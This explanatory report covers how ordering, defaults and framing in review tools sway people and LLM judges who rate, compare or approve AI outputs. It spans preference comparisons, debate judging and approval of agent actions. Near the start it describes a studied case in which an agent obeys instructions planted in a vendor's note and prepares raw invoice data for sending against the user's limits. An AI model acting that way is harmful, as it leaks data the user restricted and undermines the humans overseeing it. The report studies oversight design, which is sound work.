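# How the ordering, ranking and framing of AI outputs affect the people who check them

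## What reviewers see and why it can change their verdict

Reviewers are people who judge, rank, label or approve the outputs or actions of AI systems. They do this to produce training data, compare models, catch mistakes, and decide whether an AI agent (a program in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools) may take its next step. The tool they use has a presentation layer, which is everything in the tool that can change while the output under review stays the same, such as the order of items, the defaults, the wording, the layout and the display of the AI's confidence. The presentation layer can affect what a reviewer decides.

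*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles a user's supplier invoices. The user has told it that the outside auditor should receive only totals. While working, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then requests approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so the action is forbidden only because of the file's history.

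A reviewer could see this request with the user's original instruction and a complete log of events in time order, including the selection of the raw rows. Or the screen could also have, just above the decision buttons, a short statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the proposed action would send it to the auditor. The statement adds no facts to those on the first screen and does not call this a violation.

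Hossain and colleagues gave each screen to 20 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. Reviewers with the log approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests, and reviewers with the statement approved 29 of 120. After statistical adjustment, reviewers with the statement approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests (95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). The statement probably helped, but the study is too small to exclude no effect. Approvals of harmless requests barely differed (105 of 120 with the log, 103 with the statement), so there is little sign that the statement made people refuse everything. Another 20 volunteers saw only a bare prompt with a short description of the action, and approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. That gap is much larger, but the bare prompt also withheld facts, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of presentation.

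### Five review tasks

Approving an agent's action is one of five common review tasks. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a deployed scientific computing platform whose coding agents can present a proposed action and wait for a yes or no before they write a file, run a command or submit a workflow. The agents can read logs or documentation without approval.

In another task, the reviewer compares two or more responses to the same prompt and picks, ranks or rates them. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 participants typed prompts, looked at responses from four models and chose the one they preferred. They then talked with all four models in a four-panel window, and ranked and scored the conversations.

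A reviewer judging a debate reads two AI systems' arguments for opposing answers and picks one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) uses debates based on detective stories with known solutions. Over six turns, one language model accuses the real culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect. A judge who has not read the story then names the guilty party.

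People who review security warnings, flagged posts or marked exams face more items than anyone can examine with equal care. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, a little under 15 seconds per answer.

The remaining task is labelling with AI help, where the reviewer sees the AI's suggestion while assigning a category or score. The exam exercise also counts as labelling, because the sheets already showed the AI's points. The two tasks are still worth separating, because a reviewer working through a list mostly decides where to spend attention, while a reviewer labelling an item decides what to record for it.

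### The basic concepts

Most of the vocabulary for describing presentation comes from psychology and behavioural economics. *Beyond nudges* (Johnson, Shu and colleagues, 2012) credits Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein with the term "choice architecture". *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) uses "choice architect" for whoever creates the environment in which people decide. For a review tool, the choice architect may be an engineer who doesn't know the term.

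| Term | Meaning | Example from review work |
|---|---|---|
| Choice architecture | The arrangement of a decision (order, defaults, wording) that can shift choices without removing options | A tool puts the agent's past steps above the "approve" and "deny" buttons |
| Position effect | A change in judgement that comes from where or when an item appears | A reviewer picks the left-hand answer, and would have picked the other had the two changed places |
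| Default | The outcome that follows if the reviewer does nothing or accepts what the tool has preselected | An agent stays paused until somebody responds |
| Anchoring | The pull of an earlier value or answer on a later judgement | A marker who would have given 4 points gives 6 after seeing the AI's 7 |
| Framing effect | A change in judgement when the same facts appear in a different description or organisation | A reviewer accepts code that "passes 95 of 100 tests" and rejects code that "fails 5 of 100" |
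| Automation bias | Following an automated suggestion when other available evidence shows it is wrong | A moderator confirms the AI's label "harmless" on a post that contains a plain threat |

A default is a setting, so a designer can identify it from the tool without observing any reviewers. Position effects, anchoring and framing effects are changes in what reviewers conclude, so finding one takes a comparison. If swapping the positions of two answers changes which one the reviewer chooses, that is a position effect. A test for anchoring changes the value shown, for example by giving the marker a 3 instead of a 7 to see whether the final mark drops. In a framing test, the facts stay fixed and the description changes. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) takes an example from the older literature, in which a doctor gives a treatment's survival rate rather than its mortality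 rate. The log and the statement in the invoice case differ in framing in this sense.

Automation bias is narrower than the rest because it always involves an error. If an anchor pulls a marker towards the correct score, that is not automation bias, however little thought the marker gave it. It is also not automation bias if the reviewer could not have seen that the suggestion was wrong. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) points out that the bias can arise even when a person keeps formal authority.

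One design feature can fall under several terms. If a form already contains the AI's label when the reviewer opens it, the label is an anchor, because the reviewer sees it before judging. It is also a default, because it becomes the record if the reviewer just clicks "next". Printing the label beside an empty field keeps the anchor but removes the default. If the reviewer accepts a wrong prefilled label when the screen shows contrary evidence, that is also automation bias, whether the cause was the anchor, the default or trust in the system.

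### What human verdicts are for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards outputs that a second model predicts people will prefer. In the standard procedure, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out, developers first train the language model on human demonstrations of good responses. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. From these choices a reward model learns a score r for every response, usually on the assumption that

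P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If responses A and B have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If A leads by one point, the chance is about 73%. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The same kind of comparison is also used to rank finished models.

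The formula has a term for each response but none for the screen where a reviewer compared them, so any influence of the screen ends up in the scores or the noise. In an example from Liu, Shi and Sun, two models are asked who the South African president is. One answers only "Jacob Zuma", and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The reviewer prefers the longer answer. The recorded choice alone does not show whether accuracy, length, cautious tone or position on the screen decided it.

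Debate is a proposal for helping human judges with questions they would struggle to settle alone. *AI safety via debate* (2018) describes the simplest version as a game in which two agents receive a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making statements. The judge reads everything and picks the winner, perhaps under the instruction to choose "the agent who said the most useful true thing". If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, an agent's best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly and expose whatever its opponent has left out. This strategy depends on the judge because, as Liu and colleagues observe in their study of detective debates, exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. Training would reward agents for the way they present their arguments if that were what the judge responded to.

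In approval work, the verdict takes effect at once. A "yes" to the invoice request sends the file, whereas a preference between two answers joins a pool of thousands. Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. A reviewer with a bare approval prompt has the power to refuse, and may well be alert and conscientious, but lacks the knowledge to recognise a problem.

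### Why no display is neutral

Johnson and colleagues argue that "there is no neutral architecture", which means that no display would leave the reviewer's judgement alone. Two answers side by side have a left and a right, stacked answers have a top and a bottom, and answers in sequence have a first and a last. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, makes the same point about shops, menus and websites, all of which put some things where people see them first. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, still holds that it is pointless to object to choice architecture in general but can be reasonable to object to a particular nudge.

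Defaults are just as hard to avoid. Johnson and colleagues argue that every presentation has one, even if it is only that nothing happens until somebody chooses, and people select an option more often when it is the default. An approval prompt needs a set outcome for when nobody answers, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes timeout behaviour among the elements of a prompt and recommends that the agent pause rather than proceed. A designer can instead require an explicit answer, but Sunstein (2014) argues in *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism* that this also steers people, by overriding the wishes of those who would rather not choose.

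One fair objection is that although surroundings obviously influence people, nobody has to arrange them on purpose. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, accept this distinction and reserve "choice architecture" for deliberate arrangement, but they argue that the distinction loses most of its moral weight once the designer can predict the effects. In their example, a cafeteria manager who knows which layout leads to which purchases inherits a layout that the staff put together by accident, and leaves it unchanged. That manager is in the same moral position as one who had designed the layout. By the same reasoning, a team that knows its reviewers favour the top item and keeps the existing order has chosen that order.

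Ivanković and Moles argue that people can't always guard against hidden influences by thinking harder, because their capacity for reflection is limited. They give the example of a pupil who reads the cafeteria's posters about these influences and heeds them for a while, but then has exams to worry about. The point seems at least as strong for a reviewer with 15 seconds per exam answer.

Randomising the layout is a better way to avoid choosing one, and Ivanković and Moles concede that it sometimes works. But a doctor who has to describe a therapy can hardly pick the frame at random, and a designer who first rules out the harmful layouts is making choices again. In a review tool, shuffling two answers is easy and harmless, but it would be absurd to decide at random whether an unanswered request to delete a database goes ahead.

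### Removing, balancing and using an influence

A designer who cannot make a display neutral can still remove a particular influence, balance it across items, or use it deliberately to direct attention to what matters. These options call for different designs, and mistaking one for another causes much confusion.

Removal means hiding the source of the influence from reviewers. In the original PRISM study, people rated answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers hid the underlying scores of 1 to 100 so that the numbers could not act as anchors. In PRISM-X, which recruited its participants from the original study, Kirk and colleagues also replaced the models' names with labels such as "Model A" so that the names could not sway anyone. But removal can also withhold useful information. If reviewers can't see the AI's suggested label, it can't anchor them, but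 they also lose whatever the AI got right.

Balancing spreads the influence of position evenly across the items but doesn't remove it. Kirk and colleagues randomised where each model appeared on the screen. The original PRISM survey also randomised the order of a list of qualities that people might want in an AI, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) notes that each quality therefore appeared about equally often in every position. Counterbalancing makes this exactly equal by design. Suppose, for illustration, that two answers are equally good and reviewers choose the left-hand one 60% of the time. If answer A is always on the left, it wins 60% of its comparisons. If it is on the left half the time, it wins 50%, which is the right result. But the reviewers still favour the left as much as before, so their individual verdicts are no better, and a team that reports having "removed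 position bias" by shuffling has misdescribed what it did.

Something in an output will stand out anyway, so designers can choose what it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests marking irreversible actions in red and easily undone ones in green. The statement in the invoice example uses words for a similar purpose, putting the file's history where the reviewer looks before clicking. But Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent, so they link each claim to the recorded events behind it and show where evidence is missing. Their statement also draws the reviewer's attention to a fact but leaves the judgement to the reviewer.

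Which aim fits depends a lot on how the verdict is used. When ranking models over thousands of comparisons, balancing is easy and mostly sufficient, because only the average matters. Shuffling a whole queue of security warnings for fairness would be a mistake, because some warnings should come first. Balancing also doesn't help the person who has to decide about report.csv, because the file goes out only once and a different layout on the next request can't undo that.

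## Comparing answers side by side

Chatbot Arena is a well-known public website for comparing language models side by side. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from "Model A" and "Model B" next to each other, and then votes for one, declares a tie, or rejects both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which keeps reputation out of the comparison, but one answer still has to appear on the left. Whether this matters depends on how strong the position effect is compared with the difference between the answers, and a short formula puts both on the same scale.

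### A formula with an order term

Let q be the quality gap between answers A and B, positive if A is better. "Quality" here means whatever draws reviewers to an answer apart from its position, which can include its length. The reward formula in the previous section gives A a chance of σ(q) of winning. Adding an order effect o gives

P(A chosen, A first) = σ(q + o)

P(A chosen, A second) = σ(q − o).

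A positive o raises the first answer's chance of winning, and a negative o lowers it. If the answers are equally good and o = 1, the first one wins 73% of the time.

We can calculate both q and o by having reviewers compare the answers in both orders. The log-odds of a win, ln(p/(1 − p)), are the inverse of σ, so they equal q + o when A comes first and q − o when A comes second. Half their sum is q, and half their difference is o. Suppose A wins 81.8% of comparisons when it is first and 37.8% when it is second. The log-odds are 1.5 and −0.5, so q = 0.5 and o = 1. Reviewers prefer A, but the order effect is twice as large as that preference.

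Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the formula without o in 1952, giving each competitor a strength and making the log-odds of a win equal to the difference in strengths. Davidson and Beaver added the order effect in 1977. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, applies the formula to chess, where the player with the white pieces moves first and has an advantage. In a review tool, either the left-hand or the right-hand answer might have a similar advantage.

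If A is always shown first, a team can estimate only q + o, the sum of the quality gap and the position effect. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about automated judges, that showing every pair in one order mixes the position effect with any real difference between the answers. A team can separate the two without showing every pair in both orders. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove that a suitable loop of comparisons is enough in *DIAL*, a method for correcting the verdicts of LLM judges (language models that compare answers in place of people). Suppose reviewers see A before B, B before C, and C before A. Adding the three log-odds cancels the quality gaps and leaves 3o.

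Some designs can't separate the effect of position from the quality of the answers, even with more data. If a team always puts its new model on the right and its older models on the left, people may choose the right-hand answer because of its position or because the new model is better.

### How much order affects people

The most informative figures on human raters come from PRISM-X, because Kirk and colleagues randomised the positions. Participants from 52 countries ranked the four models in each of four rounds on different themes, such as their values or emotional wellbeing. Without a position effect, each position would be expected to get about 25% of the top rankings. The actual shares, from first position to last, were 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6%. Only the last position had a statistically significant advantage, with odds of a top ranking 1.19 times those of the first (p = 0.006).

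That effect is small, but it could matter when models are closely matched. In the study, the best model's odds of a top ranking were 1.7 times the generic model's, and the runner-up's were 1.6 times. If researchers had always shown the runner-up last, they could well have picked the wrong model as the best.

Kirk and colleagues describe the effect as a mild rightward bias and connect it with how people attend to layouts in left-to-right languages. The shares alone can't distinguish this bias from a preference for whatever people read last.

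*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an older dataset for training reward models, shows how hard such figures are to interpret without randomisation. Three to five annotators compared each pair of answers and called one slightly better, better or much better. After the researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts on each pair, the second answer was preferred in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Most of this gap came from "slightly better" verdicts, which favoured the second answer in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%.

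This might be a position effect, but Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have supplied more of the second answers. The annotators also scored each answer for helpfulness, and the second answer had the higher score in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for the first. That difference could reflect stronger models, but it could also reflect order, because the annotators scored each answer while looking at both. Even if order caused the whole gap, the effect would be modest, because the second answer won 53.3% of the tasks that had a winner, which corresponds to an o of about −0.13.

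*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) presents a multilingual benchmark of human preferences for testing LLM judges, and its data show a gap in the other direction. Excluding ties, annotators preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of judgements on four of the five criteria. Each pair was labelled only once, by one annotator, so these percentages alone don't show whether people favoured the A position or the A answers were better.

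*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reports that humans preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time in 27,734 comparisons with randomised positions. This doesn't show whether position affected the human voters, because Wedgwood and colleagues randomised the positions after the votes were cast, when they combined three existing datasets. The voters had seen the answers in whatever arrangement the original tools used, and shuffling stored pairs afterwards produces an even split no matter how strongly voters favoured one side. The 50% is a sensible baseline for the LLM judges, which were given the answers in the new order.

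A more direct test is to swap the order of the answers and see whether the verdict changes. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and automated evaluation across languages, repeated a random 10% of comparisons with the options flipped. Human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had crowd workers compare answers in both orders and counted how often the same position won twice. The human rate was 20%, compared with 32% for the language model Vicuna. Someone choosing by coin toss would pick the first answer both times in about 25% of cases (½ × ½).

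A rate under 25% can still reflect a position effect, because a reviewer with firm preferences who ignored position would score close to zero. But some verdicts would change even without the swap, because people are inconsistent. In PRISM-X, participants ranked the four conversations and also rated them from 0 to 100 in the same round, and the two measures agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time.

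Inconsistency and order effects produce different patterns in a swap test. The table shows the formula's results for the earlier example and for a case in which order has no effect, assuming that the two verdicts are independent.

| Result when a pair appears in both orders | q = 0.5, o = 1 | q = 0.5, o = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A wins both times | 30.9% | 38.7% |
| B wins both times | 11.4% | 14.3% |
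| The first answer wins both times | 50.9% | 23.5% |
| The second answer wins both times | 6.9% | 23.5% |

Nearly half the verdicts change even without an order effect, but those changes favour each position equally, whereas an order effect makes them favour one. The ratio of "first wins both" to "second wins both" is e^(2o) for any value of q, so a team with both counts can estimate o from the changed verdicts even when some pairs are close and others are not. Koo and colleagues give only the larger count for their human reviewers, so we don't know how strongly those reviewers' changed verdicts favoured one position.

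On this evidence, position probably shifts human comparisons of written answers by a few percentage points. But few studies have tested this directly, and an average can hide opposite preferences. If half the reviewers favour the answer on the left and half favour the one on the right, the overall split is even, though many individual verdicts still depend on the layout.

### How LLM judges differ

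Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated users, with GPT-4o playing each participant from a written profile. When the simulated users ranked the real participants' conversations, they ranked the first-listed model top 33.8% of the time and the last-listed one 15.0%. When they held their own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. The human participants had leaned slightly towards the last position. A person can look back and forth between panels, but the model receives the conversations as one long sequence, and Kirk and colleagues attribute the difference to this input format.

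Other LLM judges choose the second answer more often. In the shuffled comparisons of Wedgwood and colleagues, GPT-5.1 chose it 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. In the *BayesJudge* (2026) swap tests on text summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the second in both orders 68 times and the first in both orders 38 times.

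A judge can also change its verdict when the answers are swapped, even if it has little overall preference for either position. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve LLM judges and found that they chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of decisions, and whichever came second in 4.2%. Only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap. Qwen3-32B, one of the judges, had almost no average preference for either position, yet it kept its verdict just 68.1% of the time. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, found that eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap in 31.4% of cases on average, and the most consistent judge did so in 24.4%.

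Sending an automated judge the same request twice is an easy way to control for randomness. *JEV versus LLMs* sent 493 identical requests twice and got the same winner 98.6% of the time. Reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, so randomness explains only a small part of the changes. The direction of the order effect also differed between the two studies, which suggests that it depends on the question rather than being a fixed trait of the model. This control is harder to run with people, because they may remember what they chose.

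These differences in size and direction make LLM judges a poor substitute for people when testing whether a comparison screen affects reviewers. An LLM judge might show a large position effect that reviewers don't have, or favor the opposite side.

### Breaking ties and overturning preferences

A reviewer who finds two answers equally good and has no tie button may choose the one on the left. This does little harm, because neither answer was better. Another reviewer may slightly prefer the answer on the right but still choose the one on the left because of its position, which makes the verdict wrong. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) argue in *Fragile Preferences* that research on order effects has rarely separated tie-breaking from distorted preferences, in people or in machines.

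Repeated trials at two temperatures can show whether a language model's preference between two options is robust, fragile or absent. Temperature controls how random the model's output is. A preference is robust if the model picks the same option in both orders at zero temperature and still favours it at a higher temperature. It is fragile if the choice depends on order at zero temperature, but one option wins more often at a higher temperature over many trials balanced across both orders. If neither option wins more often even then, the model is indifferent.

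Yin and colleagues give an example in which a bonus for the first option hides a judge's preference. Option a is worth 5 points, option b is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. If a is first, it wins by 5.2 to 5.1. If b is first, it wins by 5.3 to 5. An observer who sees the judge always choose the first option might conclude that it has no preference between a and b. With random noise between −0.4 and +0.4 added to the first option's value, a wins 62.5% of the time when it is first, and b wins 87.5% of the time when it is first. Averaged over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference for b that the bonus had overridden whenever a came first.

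The same thing happened with real models. Yin and colleagues asked three of them to choose between paint colours for a child's room, at four levels of quality. At zero temperature, each model chose the option in the same position at least 98% of the time at every level, which looks like pure tie-breaking. At a higher temperature, the models showed a significant preference for particular colours in eight of the twelve combinations of model and quality level. In one comparison of CVs, a model chose one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other.

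When q = 0 in the formula, order only breaks ties. When q is not zero but o is larger than q, order overturns the typical verdict, as in the running example, where A is the better answer but loses most comparisons in which it comes second.

Order effects show up mainly in close comparisons, but they still matter there because small real differences are often what a comparison is supposed to detect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on LLM judges, found that GPT-4's position bias was most noticeable between models of similar ability and could almost vanish when their abilities differed a lot. Another early paper, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), found that GPT-4 contradicted itself more often after a swap when the gap in scores was small. The formula predicts this pattern even if o never changes. With o = 1, moving an answer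 from second to first place raises its chance of winning by 46 percentage points when q = 0, but by only 10 points when q = 3.

Showing human reviewers the same pair repeatedly in both orders can serve a similar purpose to a model's temperature setting, because people's choices vary on their own. If A wins half the time across both orders, the order was deciding between answers that reviewers liked equally. The order was reversing a preference for A if A reliably wins more than half the time overall but loses when it is shown second.

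This reasoning is safe only when the repeated verdicts come from the same reviewer. Suppose 38% of a group always choose A, 18% always choose B, and the remaining 44% see no difference and take whichever answer is first. A wins 82% of comparisons when it is first and 38% when it is second, just as in the running example, although order has not overturned anyone's preference. To tell whether order is overturning preferences or only deciding for indifferent reviewers, a team can collect several verdicts from each reviewer with the order swapped, spaced out so that they don't remember the pair, or it can add a tie button. If most of the reviewers who follow position are indifferent, they should press it, and the order effect in the remaining verdicts should shrink. None of the human studies above settles whether overturned preferences or indifference is more common.

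### What random order leaves behind

With random order, A is first in about half of its comparisons, so in the running example it wins (81.8% + 37.8%)/2 = 59.8% of them. Without an order effect, it would win σ(0.5) = 62.2%. Random order keeps the order effect from favouring either answer overall, but the effect still makes the difference between them look smaller than it is.

Cai and colleagues prove that this always happens when both q and o differ from zero. The better answer's averaged win rate is still above 50%, but closer to 50% than it should be. Here A's lead over an even split falls from 12.2 points to 9.8. A team would need roughly 1.6 times as many comparisons to detect the smaller lead with the same confidence.

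How much this matters depends on who is judging. If o is 0.13, the highest value HelpSteer2-Preference suggests for people, the averaged rate is still 62.2% to one decimal place. If o is 2, it falls to 55.3%. Random order therefore loses almost nothing on average when human reviewers have a weak position bias, but it can hide most of the difference when the judge is a strongly biased LLM.

Recording the order of each comparison and including o in the analysis corrects for the loss. The tool already sets the order, so recording it adds only one column of data. Cai and colleagues tested this on judgements from five order-sensitive LLM judges, using a design in which deliberately few comparisons (5%) had the reverse order. Scores that ignored order became clearly worse at predicting human votes, while scores from a formula with an order term remained stable. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with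 the bpcs Package* (2021) describes software for fitting such formulas, with or without ties.

However, a single value of o may be too simple. Glickman found in 19,453 games between chess masters that draws were more likely between stronger players, with weaker evidence that the advantage of playing white also grew with strength. His formula therefore lets the order effect depend on the two players' average strength. The language models that Yin and colleagues tested favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. Opposite effects like these could cancel out in a mixed set of comparisons and give an o near zero. Estimating o separately for strong and weak pairs would reveal them.

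### Choosing a design

Random order with one verdict per pair is the cheapest arrangement, but it can't show whether any particular verdict depended on the layout.

Having the same reviewer judge both orders does reveal this, but it doubles the work. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) tested chatbots' empathy by having an LLM evaluator judge 500 items in both orders, which took 1,000 calls. An answer won only if the evaluator preferred it both times, and everything else counted as a tie. This rule is cautious, but in the running example it would turn 58% of pairs into ties. A would win 73% of the rest, compared with 62.2% if there were no order effect. Win rates under this rule are therefore not comparable with ordinary ones.

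Human reviewers may also recognise a pair and repeat their earlier choice to be consistent, which would make the test understate the order effect. A delay between the two showings helps. Monitoring a tool does not require repeating every comparison. *PARIKSHA* repeated 10% of its comparisons with the order flipped, which adds a tenth to the work and is enough to estimate the order effect, though not to correct each verdict.

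Showing the two orders to different reviewers avoids the memory problem, and it needs no extra verdicts if several people already judge each pair, as in HelpSteer2-Preference. But reviewers also disagree for reasons other than order. Before Wang and colleagues removed outlying verdicts, agreement between their annotators was 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A disagreement about one pair therefore doesn't show that order mattered, but the effect of order becomes visible across many pairs.

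A tie button can go with any of these arrangements. Davidson proposed a formula for ties in 1970, and Glickman shows how H. A. David later combined it with the order effect. Write m for q + o when A is first and q − o when A is second. The chances of "A", "B" and "tie" are then proportional to

e^(m/2), e^(−m/2) and ν,

where ν sets how common ties are. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) notes that its suitable value differs from one application to another. If ν = 1 and m = 0, a third of verdicts are ties. In the running example with A first, A gets 59%, B 13% and ties 28%. The ratio of A's wins to B's is the same as without a tie button, so in this formula ties don't weaken the order effect at all. If real reviewers use position mainly to break ties, the formula is wrong on this point and a tie button helps more than it predicts.

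Wang and colleagues left out a button for equally good answers because they wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice. This reasoning has some merit, since annotators still preferred one answer overall in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. It is weaker when the answers often don't differ on the quality being judged. In the *PRIMEAPE* annotations, people declared a tie in 13.8% of judgements of overall quality, but in 72.4% of judgements of truthfulness and 94.6% of judgements of safety. If annotators had to choose the safer answer, they would be choosing without seeing a difference in almost every pair, and the answers' position could easily decide the choice.

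One weakness of tie buttons is that people use them differently. Mikhailov and colleagues report ties in 2.5% of Hindi comparisons of naturalness and 95.1% of French ones. With a small team of annotators, that gap may reflect personal habits as much as the answers. A plain "tie" also doesn't distinguish two good answers from two bad ones. Chatbot Arena avoids this with a separate "both are bad" button.

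| Design | Cost | What a team learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, one verdict per pair | No extra verdicts | A fair ranking on average, and o if the tool records positions | No check on any single verdict |
| Both orders, same reviewer | Twice the verdicts, or a tenth more for a 10% sample | Which verdicts change after a swap | Reviewers may remember the pair |
| Both orders, different reviewers | At least two verdicts per pair | The order effect across many pairs | Ordinary disagreement hides it in any single pair |
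| Tie button, with any of the above | Fewer decisive verdicts | Where reviewers see no difference | People differ in how readily they press it |

For a leaderboard or a training set, a reasonable default is to randomize the order, record the positions, and also show a small sample in reverse order. When a single comparison has serious consequences, such as deciding which of two models to release, a team can justify using a larger group of reviewers, split evenly between the two orders. If the two halves pick different winners, the team should treat the result as unsettled and collect more verdicts.

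## Arranging a debate for a human judge

When two answers appear side by side, their order is set only once, and swapping them is enough to check whether it affects the judge. In a debate, order can matter at more points, because each side speaks several times and may respond to the other. The designer has to decide who speaks first and who speaks last. Debaters can take turns sequentially, so that one sees the other's speech before replying, or simultaneously, so that both write each round without seeing what the other is writing. The designer also chooses when the judge gives a verdict and whether to use one judge or several.

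Three studies with human judges made these choices differently. Liu and colleagues used detective debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used debates about COVID-19. In all three, the debaters were language models and the researchers knew the right answers.

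| Choice | Liu and colleagues | Carro and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | Alternating, three per side | Simultaneous, three rounds | Debater A, debater B, then the judge, for three rounds |
| Who comes first | The same side throughout each story | Either side, because each debate has two versions | Debater A in every round |
| When the judge answers | Once, after the last speech | Before and after the debate | Before and after the debate |
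| Number of judges | One at a time | One at a time, and in small groups | One at a time |

### Primacy, recency and the timing of the verdict

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) defines two opposite order effects in the usual way. Primacy means favouring the information a person meets first, and recency means favouring what they meet last. In 1992, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a belief-adjustment model to explain when each occurs. Much depends on whether people revise their opinion after each piece of evidence or only once, at the end.

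Let S be the strength of a judge's belief that debater A is right, from 0 to 1, and let e be the strength of a speech on the same scale. For evidence that counts clearly for or against a claim, the model gives

S_new = S_old + β(1 − S_old)e, if the speech supports A

S_new = S_old − αS_old e, if the speech opposes A.

The constants α and β, also between 0 and 1, describe how sensitive the judge is to opposing and supporting evidence. A speech against A removes a share of the judge's current belief in A, so it lowers that belief most when the belief is high. Hogarth and Einhorn call this a contrast effect.

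Suppose a judge starts at 0.5, α and β are both 1, and A and B speak alternately, twice each. Every speech has strength 0.5. A's opening raises the judge's belief to 0.75, B's reply halves it to 0.375, A's next speech brings it back to 0.69, and B's last speech lowers it to 0.34. The judge ends up favouring B, who spoke last, even though the speeches were equally strong.

A judge who waits until the end may form an opinion from the opening speech and then adjust it once, based on an overall impression of the later speeches. A's opening again gives 0.75. Of the other three speeches, two are for B and one is for A, so if the overall impression is their average, it opposes A with a strength of only 0.17. Adjusting once for that impression lowers the belief to 0.63, so the same four speeches now lead the judge to favour A, who spoke first.

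Hogarth and Einhorn's model gives good reason to expect an order effect in AI debates, but it doesn't establish its direction. They expected people to update their opinions as they go when the evidence is complicated, even if nobody asks for an opinion until the end, because it is difficult to hold everything in mind. That would favour the last speaker. They also expected people to pay less attention as a long series goes on, which would favour the first. An AI debate usually has few speeches, but each can contain several claims, so it is hard to say which pattern describes a person reading one.

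A team running a debate may want to be cautious about asking judges for a score after every speech. The scores would show which arguments changed a judge's mind, but asking for them encourages step-by-step updating and could give the last speaker an advantage. The team could first ask only half its judges for these scores and compare the two groups' final verdicts.

Language models would be a poor substitute for people in such a test, as they are in side-by-side comparisons. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* that the timing of a judgement affects primacy and recency differently in many models than in people. The position effects were also stronger in newer models than in their predecessors.

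### Manipulative styles in detective debates

Liu and colleagues built their debates from four short mysteries about minor crimes. In each debate, both sides first retold the facts without accusing anyone, then made their accusations, and finally gave rebuttals. The debaters could choose and interpret facts from the story but not invent any.

Each story had one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a style designed to exploit a weakness in human judgement. The anchoring style kept returning to one early fact as the standard for everything else. Another style dressed ordinary evidence in legal or forensic jargon, a wordy style added detail and an extra supporting reason, and a fallacious style relied on a device such as a false dilemma. Each style appeared on the culprit's side and on the innocent suspect's side, in two variants, which makes 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.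 ("The culprit's side" here means the debater who correctly accuses the culprit.)

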